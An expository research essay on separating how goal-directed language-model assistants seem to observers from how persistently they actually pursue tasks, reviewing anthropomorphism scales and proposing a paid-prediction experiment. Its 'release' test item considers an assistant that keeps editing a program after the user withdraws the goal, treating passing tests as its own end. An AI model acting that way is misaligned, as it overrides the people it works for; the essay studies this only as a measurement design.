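# Experimental Designs That Separate Perceived from Actual Goal-Directedness in Language Models

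## Perceived and actual goal-directedness, and how an experiment can separate them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build assistants on these models, and many assistants now also run code, edit files and work through tasks with dozens of steps. Users judge what an assistant is trying to do, and whether it will keep at it, largely from how it talks. Testing whether those judgments are accurate requires measuring both the judgments and the model's behaviour.

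Suppose two assistants are each asked to repair a program so that it passes its tests. The first writes that it really cares about getting this right and will keep working on it. After one failed repair, it returns the broken program with a kind apology. The second writes almost nothing. It tries a repair, reads the error message, tries another, discovers that a file is missing, rebuilds the file, and stops at the eleventh attempt, when the tests pass. Someone who saw only the messages would probably expect more persistence from the first assistant, while someone who saw only the log of actions would expect more from the second.

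The log is evidence about *goal-directedness*, the degree to which a system uses the capabilities it has to bring about a particular outcome, and keeps doing so when circumstances change. An assistant that fails because it cannot program is not less goal-directed for that reason, and the first assistant's early exit suggests weaker goal-directedness only if it could have made a second attempt. Several formal measures of goal-directedness exist, and they differ in how they separate effort from ability. None of them requires the system to feel anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy and without human-like motives, and goal-directedness as defined here requires no more than that.

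*Perceived goal-directedness* is the degree to which human observers judge, or predict, that a system will pursue an outcome. It depends on the observers as well as the system, so two people can read the same transcript and disagree. Observers infer goals or intentions from *agency cues*, which are observable features of the output such as "I want" or a warm tone. Freire and colleagues similarly distinguish the human-like features that designers give a system from users' interpretation of them. They also caution that attributing psychological properties to an artificial system is not always a mistake. For example, the second assistant's user describes its behaviour fairly accurately in thinking "it is trying to get the tests to pass".

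### Wording that suggests a goal

DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the fullest catalogue of such cues in text in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. They gathered 395 exchanges from 50 sources (news articles, social media posts, research papers) in which someone had described a system's output as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers annotated each output, and the team kept adding sources until they found no new kinds of expression. They identified 19 types. Expressions of intention, which include phrases like "I will" and "I try", are the closest to goals. Statements of wanting fall under expressions of perspective, and warmth falls under expressions of agreeableness. Each suggests some later behaviour that a test could look for.

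| Kind of expression | Example in DeVrio and colleagues | Behaviour that would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | "I will strive to be more thoughtful and accurate" | Fewer errors of the same kind later in the conversation |
| Wanting | "I desire to learn more about the world" | Gathering information when no task calls for it |
| Agreeableness | "I am ready to do whatever I can to help" | Continued work after a first failure |
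| Vulnerability | "Please just end this conversation" | Leaving the conversation when the system has the means to |

A less obvious cue is the word "try", which hints at a goal that might not be reached and so suggests self-assessment as well as intention. A disclaimer such as "I'm just a language model!" may fail to remove the impression of a mind, because it also looks like self-assessment. DeVrio and colleagues marked anything that some reader might find human-like, and they did not measure how much each type of cue affects readers. Their list therefore supplies candidate cues for an experiment, which would still need to measure how much each one affects judgments about goals.

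### How training could change the talk, the pursuit or both

Developers make an assistant in stages. They first adjust a network's numerical weights until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a *base model*, which has had no training to act as an assistant. It continues whatever text it is given, such as a forum quarrel or a diary. It can produce "I want" in the styles of thousands of different writers, because the people who wrote its training text wanted things.

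The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example dialogues in which a person or another model has written the replies a good assistant would give. The model still learns by predicting text, but that text now comes from one sort of speaker, and the model picks up that speaker's manner. Much of what users recognise as an assistant's voice can come from this stage, before anyone has rated any replies.

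The next stage is preference tuning, in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher with that model. Other methods skip the second model and directly raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Either way, the result is a *preference-tuned model*. Developers save copies of the model during training, called *checkpoints*. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after a stage is the direct way to find out what that stage did.

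Preference tuning could affect how a model talks and how it pursues a goal differently, because raters respond to what they see. If they see single replies and prefer warm ones, training favours warmth and may not change what the model does late in a long task that no rater watched. If they see and reward finished work, a model that retries will score better, and persistence may grow. If they accept pleasant replies that admit defeat, training could teach the model to give up early. Talk and pursuit can also change together, because a model that has just written "I'll keep trying" has those words in its context when it computes its next step, and in human writing such a promise usually precedes more trying.

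Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable results, such as programs that must pass tests. This rewards a model for completing the task, without relying on a person's impression of its output. A difference between a base model and a released assistant may therefore come from any of these kinds of training, so a claim about preference tuning needs checkpoints that differ only in preference tuning.

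### When a cue informs and when it misleads

*Cue validity* is how well a cue predicts the system's measured goal-directedness. *Cue use* is how strongly observers' judgments depend on the cue, whether or not it is valid. An experimenter can estimate the two separately from transcripts, adding only behavioural scores for validity and only observers' judgments for use.

Suppose that at one checkpoint half of an assistant's transcripts contain a promise to persist. After a failed attempt, the assistant retries in 80% of the transcripts with the promise and 40% of those without it. Observers who expect more retries after a promise are right. At a later checkpoint half the transcripts still contain the promise, but the retry rate is 60% with or without it. If observers still raise their predictions by the same amount when they see the promise, the result is *cue decoupling*, in which cue validity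 falls without a matching fall in cue use, so judgments become less accurate. The average retry rate is 60% at both checkpoints, so a study that measured only average persistence would find no change, and neither would a study that measured only ratings.

Decoupling can also come about without any change in how often promises come true. If tuning puts the promise into every transcript, the cue no longer distinguishes persistent runs from feeble ones. (The lens-model equation, a standard formula from the psychology of judgment, connects validity and use to the overall accuracy of judges across many cases.)

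An effect of style on ratings therefore shows only that raters use style as a cue. The same is true when ratings change with how other people describe a system. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested this kind of effect in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025). They assigned 470 adults without AI expertise to watch a video of under five minutes, or no video, and then to rate language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. One video explained next-word prediction, one presented the models as useful tools, and one presented them as companions. The companion video raised the mean rating to 3.37, against 2.89 with no video. The other two videos made no reliable difference. The companion group also gave higher ratings on the 35 capacities that the video never mentioned (a mean of 3.05, against 2.66 with no video), so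 they were not merely repeating what they had heard.

The items included "having intentions" and "working toward a goal", so the finding is close to perceived goal-directedness. But Chen and colleagues did not measure any model's behaviour, so we cannot tell whether the ratings were accurate. For an item like "working toward a goal", the companion video may have moved viewers closer to the truth or further from it.

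### Single and double dissociations

An experimenter can test whether ratings and pursuit change independently by changing something and recording both. The change could be to *persona style*, which is how a model presents itself, such as its warmth, formality and first-person talk, as distinct from the actions it takes. The experimenter can make this change with a *steering vector*, a direction added to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait by a chosen amount. If a warmer style raises ratings but leaves the retry rate unchanged, the result is a *single dissociation*, meaning that the change affected only one of the two measures.

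If one measure changes and the other does not, that is weak evidence that perceived and actual goal-directedness are separate, because the unchanged measure may be less sensitive. Schmidt (2008), in *Measuring unconscious cognition*, compares such a measure to an old barometer whose needle sometimes sticks when the pressure changes, until someone knocks on the case. Schmidt was studying whether people process images they cannot consciously see, where a failure to report an image may reflect a crude report task. A persistence test can also miss a change. If the assistant solves nearly every task at the first attempt, there are too few failures for its retry rate to show a change. If the tasks run for only a few steps, the test will miss *goal drift*, a model's gradual departure from an assigned goal over a long task.

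In 1955, the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger pattern (Davies, *Double Dissociation*, 2010). Damage to the brain's temporal lobes impaired people's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. That might have meant only that the visual task was easier to disrupt. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, who showed the reverse would be better evidence that the two abilities were separate. In experiments on models, a *double dissociation* is a pair of results in which one manipulation changes only the first measure and another changes only the second. For example, warmer wording might raise only the ratings, while training on difficult repairs might raise only the retry rate. Schmidt instead uses the term for a single manipulation that moves two measures in opposite directions.

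Suppose that a single property of the model, *g*, determines both the ratings, *R* = *r*(*g*), and the measured pursuit, *P* = *p*(*g*). Assume only that neither function ever falls as *g* rises. If a change to the model raises *R*, then *g* must have risen, so *P* cannot have fallen. Ratings that rise while pursuit falls therefore refute the single-property account. Schmidt's argument about conscious and unconscious information has this form, and it does not assume that either measure is sensitive enough to catch every change.

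A pair of "only" results can be less decisive. Suppose ratings respond to *g* only at high values and the retry rate responds only at low ones. A manipulation at the high end then changes only ratings, and one at the low end changes only pursuit, even though both results come from a single property. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out more generally that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. The remedy, which Davies takes from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, is to require that the results cross over. Suppose an unmodified assistant gets a mean rating of 3 and retries after 40% of failures. A warmer version gets 5 and still retries after 40%, while a version with extra repair training still gets 3 and retries after 70%. The warmer version has a higher rating but lower persistence than the version with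 extra repair training, and no single *g* can give both orderings. This comparison also relies on two differences that the experimenter can demonstrate, whereas an "only" result requires proof that something did not change.

The measures of perceived and actual goal-directedness must concern the same thing, or a dissociation between them is trivial. In *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, Schmidt and Biafora (2023) give the example of a hidden image whose shape speeds up people's responses. Testing whether people saw its colour would then be irrelevant. Similarly, a score for an assistant's retries after failed tests should be compared with raters' answers to "Will it keep trying to make the tests pass?" rather than "Does it have a mind?", which is a different topic. Even when the question is right, people may answer a different one. Schmidt and Biafora describe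 a participant who should be judging an image's shape but instead watches for a flicker at one spot on the screen. Raters could likewise base their answers on the length of an assistant's replies. This is a problem of *construct validity*, the extent to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure.

Davies insists that even a crossing double dissociation is not proof. Two tasks can share all their components and still dissociate if each relies more heavily on a different one, and the inference to separate systems is an inference to the best explanation. In experiments on language models, the conclusion is more modest. People produce the ratings and the model produces the retries, so the processes are clearly different. A double dissociation can show that what makes a model seem goal-directed to observers can vary independently of what keeps it working at a task, but not that the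 two do vary independently in the models people use, which depends on the effects of training.

### Moving shapes that chase, and shapes that only seem to

Vision scientists have already separated perceived from actual pursuit, using simple shapes on a screen. This work goes back to an animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944). Viewers described the movements of its triangles and circle as pursuit, fear and escape. Their descriptions show how readily people attribute goals, but a film like this can't measure how accurate those attributions are.

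In *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009), Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl programmed one disc, the "wolf", to pursue another, the "sheep", among distractor discs, and varied how direct the pursuit was. At a setting of 0 degrees, the wolf always headed straight for the sheep. At 30 degrees, it could head anywhere within a 60-degree window centred on the sheep, so it still closed in but less obviously. Larger angles made the pursuit even less direct. In one task, observers watched and reported whether a chase was present. In another, they steered the sheep and had to avoid capture by a wolf that looked just like the distractors.

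Observers detected direct pursuit well and became worse as the angle grew. In the steering task, people escaped most easily at the two ends of the range, because a direct wolf was easy to spot and a very indirect one was bad at catching anything. They did worst in between, where the wolf still pursued effectively but no longer looked as if it did. A rating scale would have missed this pattern. Gao, Newman and Scholl called this kind of pursuit stalking. The terse assistant is the same kind of case, because it pursues a goal that observers have trouble perceiving.

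A year later, *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010), by Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl, showed the opposite case. Its displays contained dart-shaped figures that moved at random but always pointed at a moving disc. The darts seemed to hunt the disc as a pack, although nothing was chasing it. When the darts moved in the same random way but pointed at right angles to the disc, the impression faded. The illusion made observers worse at detecting a real chase, and when they moved a disc through the display themselves, they avoided darts that faced it. In the terms used above, orientation was a cue with high use and, in these displays, no validity.

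The stalking and wolfpack examples come from different experiments with different tasks, so together they illustrate a double dissociation more than they meet the crossing requirement. Later work also found that detecting a chase took effort, which qualifies the idea that people see one at a glance. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* compared searching for a chase with searching for objects of identical colour. Each extra object on the screen added about twice as much search time when observers were looking for the chase as when they were looking for the matching colours.

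Much of the design carries over to text. Experimenters can rewrite an assistant's messages while keeping its log of actions the same, just as the darts were turned while their movement stayed the same. Instead of measuring whether people steer away from the darts, experimenters can record whether people leave an assistant unsupervised, or how much they would bet on it finishing. These choices show what people expect from the system without the need to ask them about its mind.

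Exact control over pursuit is harder to achieve with language models. An experimenter can script a mock assistant to give up after exactly two failures, and so know its persistence as precisely as the wolf's angle. With a real model, the experimenter has to measure persistence over many runs, using a measure that may be inaccurate. Readers of text also bring beliefs about AI that viewers of discs do not have about discs, and those beliefs differ from person to person and can shift after a five-minute video.

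The cues also differ in whether they can affect later actions. Turning a dart does not change where it goes next, but an assistant's words become part of the input from which it computes its next action. An instruction to sound warm may therefore change how long the assistant persists. Rewriting the messages after a run leaves the actions unchanged, so it cleanly tests whether observers use the cue. Testing whether a warm assistant behaves differently from a terse one requires new runs in each style.

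## Measuring the goals people attribute: existing scales and their weaknesses

To test whether observers judge an assistant correctly, an experimenter needs a numerical measure of what they expect it to do. Researchers usually use questionnaires, but psychologists and robotics researchers designed most of the available ones for other purposes. A scale suited to perceived goal-directedness would give higher scores when observers expect an assistant to keep working towards an outcome, but not merely because they find it friendly, lifelike or clever.

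Five instruments cover the main approaches. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) presented the Godspeed questionnaires so that robot developers could track how users perceived their machines. *Who Sees Human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) introduced the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which compares people rather than machines. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) proposed that people perceive minds along two dimensions, agency and experience, and other researchers have since turned the capacities they listed into rating scales. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) applied such scales to a fictional robot called George. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*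 (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced the InStance test, which is built around photographs of a robot. The newest of the five is the Perception of Agency scale by Trafton and colleagues (2024). Its items appear in *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, which is an online catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research.

| Instrument | Purpose | Sample items |
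|---|---|---|
| Godspeed, anthropomorphism form | To record how human-like a robot seems | "machinelike/humanlike"; "moving rigidly/moving elegantly" |
| Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire | To record how readily a person sees minds in nonhuman things | "To what extent does the wind have intentions?" |
| Agency and experience | To map the kinds of mind that people perceive | "George can make plans"; "George can experience fear" |
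| InStance test | To find out whether people explain a robot's behaviour by mental states or by mechanism | A slider between a mental and a mechanical explanation of one scene |
| Perception of Agency scale | To record how far an entity's actions seem to come from its own thoughts and feelings | "has goals"; "wanted to perform these actions" |

### Human-likeness and goals

On a Godspeed form, a rater marks a point from 1 to 5 between two opposite words. Besides the two pairs in the table, the anthropomorphism form includes fake/natural, unconscious/conscious, and artificial/lifelike. None of the pairs concerns a goal. A disc that chases another disc across a screen would score near the bottom on most of them, although observers readily describe it as pursuing something. A terse assistant that rebuilds a missing file and tries eleven repairs might score lower than a chatty one that gives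 up after one.

Researchers have still used the form to study text-only systems. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of an AI companion, used four of the five pairs. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, used the form to test whether OpenAI's GPT-4 seems less human when people see ten of its answers to a question instead of one. They found no significant differences, but with 19 participants they could have detected only a large effect.

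The Godspeed scale does well on one standard test, Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as a scale's items rise and fall together across raters. Alpha ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 in the studies that Bartneck and colleagues report. But items can rise and fall together while measuring the wrong thing. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) reports that Godspeed met 23% of the database's guidelines for building a scale. The review found no test of validity and no factor analysis, which would show whether the items form the intended groups.

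Perceived human-likeness may still go along with perceived goals. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a language model for advice on moral dilemmas. Respondents who rated the model as more human-like and more alive also rated it higher on agency, defined as autonomous and intentional action. Ratings of its intelligence and likeability had no significant association with agency. Each respondent gave all the ratings in one sitting, about an imagined system, so the association could partly reflect a habit of giving high or low marks. Even a well-established association would not let researchers substitute one rating for the other, because an experiment that varies persona style is likely to change perceived human-likeness directly.

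### Scores that describe the rater

The Waytz questionnaire has 15 items, which people answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists them all. They include items on the free will of fish, the intentions of cows and the emotions of television sets. Only one item concerns the intentions of technology, and it groups cars, computers and televisions together. No item refers to the system in a particular experiment. Waytz and colleagues wanted to measure a stable trait that would predict how much moral concern, responsibility and trust a person extends to nonhuman things.

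An experimenter can use that trait to account for differences between raters, which may be large. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a statistical model with six predictors explained 35% of the variance in how far people anthropomorphised a companion chatbot. The main predictors were the wish for social connection and people's general views of AI. If one group of raters judges a warm assistant and another judges a terse one, such differences add noise to the comparison. Having every rater judge both assistants removes much of this noise but makes the purpose of the study easier to guess. The questionnaire also has 15 control items, which help identify people who give high ratings to everything. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* quotes one that concerns how lethargic the average camera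 is.

Several recent studies have kept the mental terms and applied them to chatbots. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) has seven statements, including "The agent has intentions" and "The agent has desires". In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, similar items averaged 2.39 on a seven-point scale. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) has a narrower item about whether chatbots have "intentions (preferences and plans)".

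Such items do measure an opinion about chatbots, but averaging them mixes intentions with free will, consciousness and emotions. A rater who becomes convinced that a chatbot has feelings will therefore raise the score without changing any opinion about its aims. A mean of 2.39 is also close to the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room for a manipulation to lower it. A study of goals would do better to analyse the intention item alone and to word it about one assistant and one outcome.

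### The capacity to plan, and the likelihood of carrying on

The agency dimension looks closer to measuring the goals people attribute. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) defines agency as the capacity to plan and act, and experience as the capacity to sense and feel. Gray and colleagues found that people placed a social robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about level with a dead person on experience. People also rate ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and both ratings rise after they see three short prompts and the model's answers.

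But the ability to plan is weak evidence of persistence. A builder may draw up an excellent plan for an extension and abandon it at the first leak. Someone could judge a chatty assistant and a terse one equally able to plan, yet expect only the terse one to try again after a failed repair.

The items also don't group consistently into agency and experience. Wieringa and colleagues had people rate George on 18 capacities, then used principal component analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. In their first experiment, with 429 participants, they expected two groups but found three, the third combining morality with the understanding of emotion. When they limited the analysis to two groups, five items fell under agency and thirteen under experience. A second experiment, with 677 participants, produced the same two groups without that limit. *Mental Models of Autonomy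 and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) used a different set of scales and found three dimensions. Two studies that both report "agency" may therefore have averaged different items.

A single overall score for mind perception is even less suitable for measuring perceived goal-directedness. Across the four experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience*, overall mind perception correlated with perceived sentience at 0.84 to 0.89, which means the two scores share roughly 70% to 80% of their variance. The overall score is therefore largely a measure of perceived feeling, and a system can be goal-directed without feeling anything.

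Mind ratings can also change with how people treat a system, even when the system's own behaviour stays the same. In the first experiment by Wieringa and colleagues, some participants read that a robot's caretaker regularly re-oiled its circuits, and others read that he stabbed a scalpel into its sensors. The second group rated the robot as more capable of feeling pain. A study of assistants should therefore match the user's behaviour across transcripts. If the user insults only one assistant, raters may see more of a mind in it for that reason alone.

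Some scales describe goals in plainer words. HRI Scale Database's *Human Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES)* (2025) includes an agency subscale of four adjectives (self-reliant, rational, intentional and intelligent), of which only "intentional" comes close to describing a goal. The Perception of Agency scale is better. It includes "acts with purpose", "has goals" and "can create new goals", and it met every guideline that the HRI Scale Database reviewers applied. But it also includes "can show emotions to other people", which favors a warm assistant regardless of how it works. For two items, raters predict how well the entity would perform in a local play and how well it would host a dinner party. Both predictions concern skill rather than how the entity would respond to an obstacle, such as a broken oven.

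Good manners may also raise perceived agency. *Perceived Agency Changes Trust in Robots* (Frazier, 2022) found that people attributed more agency to a robot that followed social norms than to one that broke them. Yet a robot that pushes to the front of a queue may be pursuing its goal harder than one that waits its turn. Preference tuning has probably made assistants more polite, which could inflate their agency ratings even if their persistence does not change.

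The existing item closest to persistence is "The robot would modify its behavior if this were necessary to pursue its goals", from *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024). It is one of three goal items in a 15-item scale of perceived autonomy. *Toward RAPS* tried out the scale with 76 people, who each played three rounds of a game in which a distant robot collected resources for them. The robot asked which resource to collect next in one round, proposed a choice and asked for confirmation in another, and simply announced its choice in another. The mean autonomy rating, out of 7, was 4.1 when the robot asked, 4.4 when it proposed and 4.9 when it announced.

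Sousa Silva and colleagues expected an effect on the goal items but found none, and they suspect that the items were not diagnostic enough. That may be right, but the robot was collecting resources for its teammate in every round, so the players may have correctly seen it pursue the same goal each time. Without a separate measure of what the robot was pursuing, the result can't show whether the scale was insensitive or the players were accurate.

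### Explaining behaviour and predicting it

The InStance test is based on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take what he calls the *intentional stance* when we treat something as a rational agent and predict its behaviour from what it should believe and want. The *design stance* instead bases predictions on how a thing is built to work, as when a driver expects the brake pedal to slow the car.

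Marchesi and colleagues wrote 34 scenes, each shown in three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. For each scene, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of the robot's behaviour, such as calibration or a malfunction, and a mental one, such as curiosity or desire. Answers were scored from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental). The mean among 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, a moderate lean towards mechanism, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.83. But the averages for single scenes ran from 10.07 to 78.16, although the robot was the same throughout. A researcher could raise or lower the mean considerably by choosing different scenes, so comparisons between systems need identical scenes.

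Someone who takes Dennett's stance ends by predicting that the agent "will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs". The slider records which explanation people prefer, but not whether they make this prediction, and the first can be a poor guide to the second. Most people would explain a thermostat by its mechanism but still be confident that it will bring the room back to temperature after someone opens a window.

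The test is also hard to adapt to other systems. When Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor, participants found the task very strange and the actor robotic and unnatural. The test would not work for a machine without eyes either, because many of the mental descriptions depend on gaze or on being "surprised to see" something. A text assistant has no gaze or posture. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) examined the structure of the test more thoroughly in two further studies, but they kept the robot photographs.

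Research on language models has not settled on a replacement. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 ethically oriented studies of conversational agents. The studies largely agreed that anthropomorphism means attributing human properties to a system, but differed substantially in how they put this definition into practice. Recent teams have often written their own items or adapted existing ones. *Where the Evidence Lives* uses five items on how proactive a companion seems, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* uses adapted scales for autonomy and sentience. Proactivity is different from persistence, since an assistant could start every conversation and still drop every task. None of these scales measures whether people expect a language model to carry on after a setback.

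### What people mean by a high rating

Suppose two people read the same transcript and rate the statement "This assistant has goals" from 1 to 7. One chooses 7 because "it has goals" is a convenient way to describe software that keeps retrying. The other chooses 1 because they believe only living things can have goals. Their ratings are at opposite ends of the scale, even though both expect the assistant to try again.

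*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes at least ten attitudes that may lie behind the remark that a chatbot is conscious, some of which commit the speaker to very little. A person may also sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious yet feel guilty after insulting it. Marchesi and colleagues acknowledge that people may likewise treat a robot as if it had mental states without believing that it has any. Researchers can separate some of these cases by asking both whether an assistant seems to have a goal and whether it really has one, but this doesn't establish what either answer implies about the assistant's next action.

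People also adjust their answers to the situation. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) describes an experiment by Nass and colleagues in which participants rated a computer's performance higher when that computer asked for the evaluation than when they answered on paper or on a computer in another room. An assistant should therefore never collect ratings of itself. Bartneck and colleagues also warn that questionnaires invite socially acceptable answers. Participants who get a page of questions about a chatbot's mind after a friendly conversation with it may infer that the researcher takes the idea seriously. Some will give the answers they think the researcher wants, and others will try to show that the chatbot has not fooled them.

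### Measures that avoid the direct question

One way around these problems is to examine how people describe a system when nobody has asked about its mind. *AnthroScore* (2024) offers an automatic method. Take the sentence "The assistant kept working on the tests." The program hides the words "The assistant" and passes the rest to a masked language model, which is a model trained to fill gaps in text. It then adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to human pronouns such as "he" and "she", and does the same for non-human pronouns such as "it". The score is the logarithm of their ratio:

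*A* = log(*P*<sub>human</sub> / *P*<sub>non-human</sub>)

A score of zero means that both kinds of pronoun fit equally well. If the human pronouns had a total probability of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10, the ratio would be 3 and the score, its natural logarithm, would be about 1.1. The method takes little enough computation to run on thousands of texts. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied a version of it to research abstracts. The share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% by December 2024.

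That rise could reflect changes in beliefs, systems or just jargon. The pronouns also track personhood more than purpose. English speakers often call a dog "it" while describing how hard it is trying to reach a ball. To measure perceived goals, a researcher could instead have coders count phrases that name an outcome, such as "trying to get the tests to pass", but would need to check that measure too against what the writers expect.

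The words people use to describe an AI system can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 people who each read a packet of articles. Most packets explained language models or recommendation systems in either anthropomorphic or plainer language, and this difference had no substantial effect on readers' opinions. Another packet, read by 97 participants, warned of severe dangers from AI. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and those who read the warnings used more anthropomorphic language afterwards, though no AI system had changed. This is a reason to hold the surrounding material constant whenever free descriptions serve as a measure, as they do alongside explicit ratings in *Multi-turn Evaluation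 of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025).

Rao, Wu and Cai looked for signs of attributed intention in brain activity. Their 59 participants, all native Mandarin speakers, read short exchanges while scalp electrodes recorded electrical responses. In one exchange, a person writes "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" In the literal version, the person has eaten salad and gets the same reply. To understand the fried-chicken version as irony, the reader must assume that whoever replied meant something other than the literal words. The researchers told 30 participants that the replies came from a human and 29 that they came from an AI companion.

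Afterwards, participants sorted the replies that did not fit what came before. The AI group classified 634 as irony and 455 as misunderstanding, compared with 842 and 177 in the human group. In the recordings, responses to ironic and literal replies also differed less in the AI group. The difference in the P200, an early response that reflects the first detection of a mismatch, was 0.21 microvolts in the AI group and 0.50 in the human group. The difference in the P600, a later response that Rao and colleagues link to working out what a speaker meant, was 0.35 and 0.62 microvolts respectively. They conclude that people adopt only a partial intentional stance towards AI.

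One strength of the design is that the replies were identical and only the supposed author varied. But a reader who chooses "misunderstanding" may still think the AI had an aim. For example, a friend who mishears "chicken" as "salad" and praises the choice is still trying to be kind. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect doubts about the AI's competence.

The size of the brain response is also ambiguous. Within the AI group, participants who considered AI more trustworthy or more sincere showed a smaller P600 difference. Rao and colleagues interpret this as easier comprehension, but when they compare AI with humans, they interpret a smaller difference as a weaker attribution of intention. Both interpretations may be correct, but a response with two opposite meanings cannot serve as a score for perceived goals. Irony also involves the intention behind a single remark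 rather than a goal that persists through many steps and several failures.

### A proposal: paid predictions

Observers could instead predict what a system will do and earn more for correct predictions. Two people who expect the same behaviour would then give the same answer, even if they disagree about whether to call retrying software goal-directed. Observers would also have little incentive to flatter the assistant or the experimenter. None of the studies above used the design proposed below.

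Raters read a transcript of an assistant repairing a program, including its messages and action log, up to a certain point. The researcher restarts the same assistant from that point 20 times in each of three situations, but raters do not see these runs. Raters learn that the assistant has enough time and computing budget for further attempts, and that it has succeeded at each necessary step when asked to do only that step. Without this information, raters might give a low prediction only because they doubt the assistant's skill.

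1. **Obstruction.** The next repair fails because a file is missing, and the assistant is able to rebuild the file. In how many of the 20 runs will it either get the tests to pass or make at least three more attempts before stopping?
2. **Distraction.** The assistant comes across a note that suggests a new colour scheme for the program, which the user has not asked for. Ten actions later, in how many of the 20 runs will it have finished the repair or still be working on it?
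3. **Release.** The user writes, "We are withdrawing this program, so the tests no longer matter." In how many of the 20 runs will the assistant edit the program again?

For each item, the prediction *p* is the number of runs in which the rater expects the assistant to carry on, divided by 20, and *f* is the frequency observed in the behavioural test. *p* measures perceived goal-directedness in that situation, and *p* − *f* shows how far the rater overestimated or underestimated the assistant. Suppose raters predict on average that a chatty assistant will carry on in 16 of 20 obstructed runs, and it does so in 6. Their error is 0.80 − 0.30 = +0.50. If they predict 9 for a terse assistant that carries on in 18, their error is −0.45. These raters have ranked the two assistants in the wrong order, and a scale of human-likeness could not reveal that mistake.

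The release item should be scored separately. An assistant that works for the user should stop when the user no longer wants the repair, so raters can give a low score here and still expect the assistant to persist strongly in the other two situations. A high score would mean that raters think the assistant has come to treat passing the tests as a goal in itself. Averaging all three items would hide this difference.

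The payment rule should make honesty the best policy. After the study, the researcher draws one run at random for each item and sets *y* to 1 if the predicted behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. The rater receives $2 × [1 − (*p* − *y*)²]. Suppose the rater privately believes that the behaviour has probability *q*. The expected value of the squared error is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

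The second term does not depend on the answer, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 and answers 0.6 expects to earn $1.52. Exaggerating to 0.8 lowers this to $1.44. Eight cents is a small penalty, so the stakes may need to be higher for people to think carefully. The rule also assumes that raters do not mind risk. Those who do will move their answers towards one half, which the researcher can counter by paying in chances to win a fixed prize.

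Paying people may make them reason more coolly than they do in ordinary use. Someone who is charmed by an assistant at work may discount that charm when money depends on their judgment. Giving the same items to an unpaid group would show how large this effect is. Neither group should learn the results until the end, because feedback would teach raters which cues to trust and so change the habit being studied.

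The items also need validating, which researchers can do with scripted assistants. They can write one program that always quits after two failures and another that quits after ten, then show raters logs in which each has behaved that way several times. If the raters' predictions for obstructed runs do not clearly differ between the two programs, the items are not sensitive enough or the raters are not reading the logs. Including "has goals" from the Perception of Agency scale in the same study would show how closely that rating follows the predictions. If it follows them closely for assistants of many styles, later experiments could use the rating alone, which would cost less.

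## Measuring how persistently a model pursues a goal

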